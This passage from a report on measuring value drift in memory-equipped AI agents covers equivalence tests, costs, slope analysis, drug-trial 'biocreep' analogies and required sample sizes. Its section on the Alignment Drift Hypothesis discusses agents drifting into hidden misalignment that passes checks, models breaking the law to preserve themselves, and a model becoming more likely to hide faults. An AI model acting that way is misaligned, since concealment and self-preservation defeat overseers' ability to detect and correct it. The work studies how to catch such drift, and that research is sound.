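Researchers also need to decide before the study starts what to do with agents that crash or lose their memory files. The European Medicines Agency expects researchers to include nearly everyone they randomised and to handle missing data without making the groups look more alike. If 5 of the 51 agents with memory never finish, and would have scored 30 points lower than the rest, leaving them out would hide a fall of about 3 points in the group's average.

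The average can also hide a collapse in a few agents, so the developer should count those whose score falls below 50%. Even if none of the 51 agents falls below that, the data would still be consistent with a collapse rate of up to 5.7%.

### What the study would cost

Anthropic puts the average cost of its coding agent, Claude Code, at about $13 per developer per active day, and below $30 for 90% of users. At $13 a day, each agent would cost $520 for 40 working days. An agent that works all day unsupervised could cost much more.

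The control agents do not need to work for eight weeks, because they keep no memory between sessions. The developer can start fresh copies in week eight with the same instructions and pay only for their answers. The work then costs about $27,000 for a 5-point margin, $163,000 for 2 points and $651,000 for 1 point.

Because controls are cheap, a study can also save money by using more of them than agents with memory. With 300 fresh controls, the 5-point margin requires only 28 agents with memory, which lowers the cost of the work to about $15,000. The memory group still needs at least 26 agents, however many controls the study uses.

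The probes cost little by comparison. Suppose each question loads 50,000 tokens of memory and produces a 1,000-token answer. *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks* (Franzen, 2026) lists Opus 5.5's prices per million tokens as $20 for output, $5 for storing text in a cache and $0.20 for reading it back. If the developer stores each agent's memory once and reuses it, asking one agent 100 questions costs about $3.

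When agents cost so much more than questions, it pays to ask each agent more of them. The cheapest number of probes per agent is

*k* = √[(cost of an agent / cost of a probe) × (within-agent variance / between-agent variance)]

If an agent costs $520 and a probe costs 3 cents, this gives about 490 probes. Using 490 probes instead of 100 would save only five agents per group, and the developer would have to write nearly 400 more good questions.

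Any budget of this kind goes out of date quickly. OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, a small model, by 80% about five weeks after announcing it (Woolf, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*). The choice of model affects the cost even more, since the models listed in Willison (2026), *Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, and a new price war*, range from $0.50 to $50 per million output tokens.

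When a feasible trial is too small to exclude a difference that matters, the European Medicines Agency's draft advises researchers to acknowledge this and not to pick an "achievable" margin. By the same reasoning, a developer who needs a 2-point margin but can run only 51 agents should not test a 5-point margin instead.

### Slow drift as a slope

A single comparison in week eight does not show how the agents reached their final scores. If the developer also probes copies of each agent every week, the study can measure drift as a slope in points per week and test whether that slope is negligible.

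Ecologists needed such a test for claims that an animal population is stable. Dixon and Pechmann (2005), in *A statistical test to show negligible trend*, applied two one-sided tests to the slope of a population's logarithm over time. They proposed a margin of ±0.0346 per year (ln 2 / 20), the rate at which a population would double or halve in 20 years. They found significant evidence of no trend in one of four amphibian populations.

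For the agents, the test works as follows:

1. Fit a straight line through each agent's nine scores, from week 0 to week 8, and keep only its slope.
2. Average the slopes in each group and subtract one average from the other.
3. Claim a negligible trend if the 90% interval for the difference lies within ±0.625 points per week, which is 5 points over eight weeks.

If agents' changes over the eight weeks have a standard deviation of 8 points, the study again needs about 51 agents per group. Testing fresh controls every week shows whether the servers or the grader changed, and subtracting the controls' slope removes the effect of such changes from the result.

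Using one slope per agent also avoids counting nine related scores as nine independent observations. A developer with a single long-running agent can't do this and has to model the correlation between successive weeks. Dixon and Pechmann's program, *SAS program code to estimate regression slopes and then test equivalence*, does so for successive years. In a long series where neighbouring scores have a correlation of 0.5, the slope's true standard error is about 1.7 times what the ordinary formula gives.

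Dixon and Pechmann's *A statistical test to show negligible trend: Reply* (2008) discusses an extension by Camp and colleagues, who added a test of whether a trend is large enough to matter. This test starts by assuming that the trend is negligible. Running it alongside the test for negligible trend allows the same three verdicts as three-sided testing.

Economists face a similar problem when they need to show that two groups followed similar trends before a policy began. *Testing for equivalence of pre-trends in Difference-in-Differences estimation* (2023) derives a test that, for a single trend difference, has more power than two one-sided tests. The two methods almost coincide in a precise study and differ most when data are poor. With a margin of 5 points and a standard error of 4, two one-sided tests can never pass an agent, but the newer test would pass an unchanged agent about 11%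 of the time. The newer test still limits false claims of stability to 5%, but anyone who agrees with Schuirmann that an inadequate study should have no chance of success will prefer the older method.

A straight line can understate a sudden change. Suppose an agent's score falls by 4 points in the first week and then stays level. The fitted line falls by only 0.27 points a week, or about 2 points over the whole period, which is half of the real change. The developer should therefore require the agents to pass both the slope test and the week-eight comparison, and should publish the weekly averages.

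### From eight weeks to a year

A bound of 2 points over eight weeks allows 13 points of drift in a year if the drift continues at a constant rate, because a year contains six and a half eight-week periods.

If drift accelerates, the eight-week bound does not limit later drift. An agent that lost 2 points in eight weeks, with the loss growing as the square of time, would be about 85 points lower after a year. Memory can have uneven effects like this. For example, a few more sessions of repairing tests made Opus 4.7 far more likely to hide faults. Weekly scores can reveal acceleration within the study, but only roughly, because a slope fitted to the last five scores has about two and a half times the random error of one fitted to all nine.

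To support a claim that values change by less than 5 points a year, an eight-week study would need a margin of 5 / 6.5 = 0.77 points, assuming the change is linear. That takes about 2,100 agents per group and $1.1 million worth of work.

The alternative is to run agents for a year, and the number required depends on how far they spread apart in that time:

- If the spread stays at 8 points, 51 agents per group are still enough.
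- If each agent wanders at random, the spread grows with the square root of time, to about 20 points. The study then needs about 290 agents per group, and its work costs nearly $1 million.
- If each agent moves steadily in its own direction, the spread grows to 52 points, and the study needs almost 1,900 agents per group.

A year-long study may therefore save little or no money. It still gives better evidence for a claim about a year, because it requires no assumption about what happens after week eight. Developers who cannot wait should limit the claim to eight weeks and either repeat the test or erase the agents' memories when that period ends.

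Agents can sometimes do eight weeks' worth of tasks in a few days because they can run day and night. This shortens the study but tests a slightly different claim, because simulated users may not react to an agent's mistakes and change their requests as real users do.

### Twelve small steps

Developers also change an agent's model, its instructions or the software that manages its memory. Suppose a developer makes twelve updates and shows each time that the new version is within 2 points of the previous one. The agent's score could still have fallen by as much as 24 points in total.

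A full 24-point drop is extremely unlikely, because an update that caused a drop of exactly 2 points would pass only 5% of the time. But with 313 agents per group, an update that caused a 1-point drop would pass more than 40% of the time. If the developer reworked the updates that failed and tried again, twelve such updates could eventually pass and leave the agent 12 points worse.

Drug regulators call this problem biocreep. When a good treatment exists, giving patients a placebo may be unethical, so companies compare a new drug with an approved one and show that it is not much worse. The new drug can then become the comparator for the next one. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) report *New Drug Approval* (2010) describes the fear that this chain could lead to the approval of drugs no better than a placebo. GAO found non-inferiority trials in 43 of 175 applications for new drugs,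 and the FDA approved 18 of those 43 based on such trials. FDA Law Blog's *GAO issues report on non-inferiority studies* (2010) notes that GAO found no evidence of biocreep, but 18 approvals for many different diseases are a small sample for detecting a slow decline.

Everson-Stewart and Emerson (2010), in *Bio-Creep in Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials*, simulated the process in runs that began with a placebo trial of an effective drug, followed by ten trials in which a new drug had to keep at least half of its comparator's benefit. When each drug's effect stayed constant from trial to trial, a nearly useless drug was approved in at most 6% of runs. This rose to 16.3% when the share of patients who could respond to any of the drugs fell steadily, and to 48% when the analysis also did not account for uncertainty about the comparator's effect.

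In the scenario the paper examines in detail, the useless drugs typically appeared late, around the ninth trial. They were more likely to appear when the first trial had overestimated the first drug's benefit, since every later trial depended on that estimate. A developer should therefore measure the original agent very precisely. Fresh copies cost little to run, so the developer can test several hundred.

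In medicine, the remedy is to keep referring back to the start of the chain. *A victim of its own progress*, an article about migraine trials, recommends basing the margin partly on the comparator's original placebo trials. *The DURATIONS randomised trial design* avoids the problem by testing all treatment durations in one trial.

Both remedies are easier with software than with drugs. The developer can keep the original model, instructions and memory system, and compare every new version with them. Showing that the twelfth version is within 2 points of the original takes 313 agents of each version, the same number needed to compare the twelfth with the eleventh.

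If the original is no longer available, perhaps because a provider has withdrawn the model, the developer can add up the estimated changes from all twelve comparisons. Each estimate has a standard error of about 0.68 points, so if the comparisons used separate agents, the total has a standard error of 0.68 × √12, or 2.4 points. Its 90% interval extends 3.9 points on either side of the estimate. Adding up twelve margins of 2 points would give a much wider range of 24 points on either side of zero, but the narrower interval assumes that the probes measured the same thing throughout.

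That assumption can fail in the same way as the assumption of constant drug effects in the simulation. If newer models recognise the questions or have seen them in training, the probes lose sensitivity, so even a comparison with the original can miss a real change. The developer should repeat the positive control with each update.

### Does repeated modification lead to misalignment?

Small changes in an agent's values might cancel out, or they might tend to add up in a harmful direction. *Will AI systems drift into misalignment?*, by Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal, examines the Alignment Drift Hypothesis, which holds that an initially aligned AI system will generally become misaligned after enough modifications, even if developers keep selecting for alignment with fixed, unreliable measures.

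In one scenario, an agent with long-term memory works for months and its values gradually change. Developers correct the drift they can see, but agents whose drift goes undetected stay in service, so hidden misalignment becomes more common. Part of the argument that drift would be harmful is that an aligned system is in a very specific state, and there may be many more ways to be misaligned while appearing aligned.

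Clymer and colleagues also give the main objection, which is that appearing aligned while being misaligned is a very specific state too. The hypothesis therefore holds only if hidden misalignment is much more common among possible systems than alignment, and if gradual change can lead from one to the other. They know of no test of either claim.

They support the claim with the goal drift that Arike and colleagues found, and with research in which fine-tuning on harmless data weakened safety training. As evidence against it, they cite DeepSeek-R1-Zero, whose written reasoning seems mostly benign even though its developers did not train it to be honest or harmless.

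Clymer and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama 3 70B and GPT-4o mini on ordinary instructions that neither rewarded nor discouraged alignment, then gave the models scenarios in which they could break the law to preserve themselves. Llama's behaviour changed little. GPT-4o mini's misalignment rose and then fell, which the hypothesis does not predict. The researchers call these results inconclusive and think the hypothesis is probably false for current agents. Two models and one training dataset cannot settle whether the hypothesis is true, and no finite study could, because the hypothesis does not specify how many modifications are enough. An equivalence test can answer a narrower question, such as how far an agent has moved after twelve updates.

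Clymer and colleagues simulated a population of 10,000 agents, each with its own chance of becoming misaligned at every step. Developers removed the misaligned agents they could detect and replaced them with aligned ones whose traits came from the surviving population. Agents that drifted quickly were removed early, so alignment fell only with the logarithm of the number of steps. If an agent's score followed a similar curve, a loss of 2 points in eight weeks would become about 3.6 points in a year, instead of the 13 predicted by a straight-line extrapolation. But the speed of the decline depended heavily on how many slow-drifting agents the population contained at the start. The simulation also left out several things that Clymer and colleagues suggest could accelerate drift, including longer memories in future agents and the spread of harmful ideas from one agent to another.

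The hypothesis also gives a reason not to reuse the same questions indefinitely. A developer who uses the same 100 questions to accept or reject every update is selecting for versions that do well on those questions, whatever else has changed. It is safer to keep the original agent and put each new set of questions to both it and the latest version. The developer should also reserve some questions that are never used to decide which version to deploy.

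### How much evidence each claim needs

The table uses a 5% error rate for each one-sided test. For claims that compare two groups, the figures give 80% power and assume no true change unless stated otherwise. Figures for claims about average scores use the assumed spreads and 100 probes per agent. For claims based on a clean record, the figure is the minimum needed.

| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
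| After eight weeks, memory has changed the average score by less than 5 points | 51 agents per group, or 29 pairs if pairing removes half of the between-agent variance |
| The same claim, if the true change is 2.5 points | 145 agents per group |
| After eight weeks, memory has not lowered the average score by 5 points or more | 37 agents per group |
| After eight weeks, memory has changed the average score by less than 2 points | 313 agents per group |
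| After eight weeks, memory has changed the average score by less than 1 point | 1,251 agents per group |
| Memory will change the average score by less than 5 points in a year, judging from eight weeks and assuming a straight line | About 2,100 agents per group |
| The twelfth version of an agent is within 2 points of the original | 313 agents of each version |
| Fewer than 5% of agents with memory have collapsed | 59 agents, none collapsed |
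| Fewer than 1% of agents with memory have collapsed | 299 agents, none collapsed |
| A harmful act that occurs in 1% of sessions has not become more common by 0.1 points or more | About 122,000 trials per condition |
| A harmful act occurs in fewer than 1 in 100,000 sessions | About 300,000 trials, none harmful |
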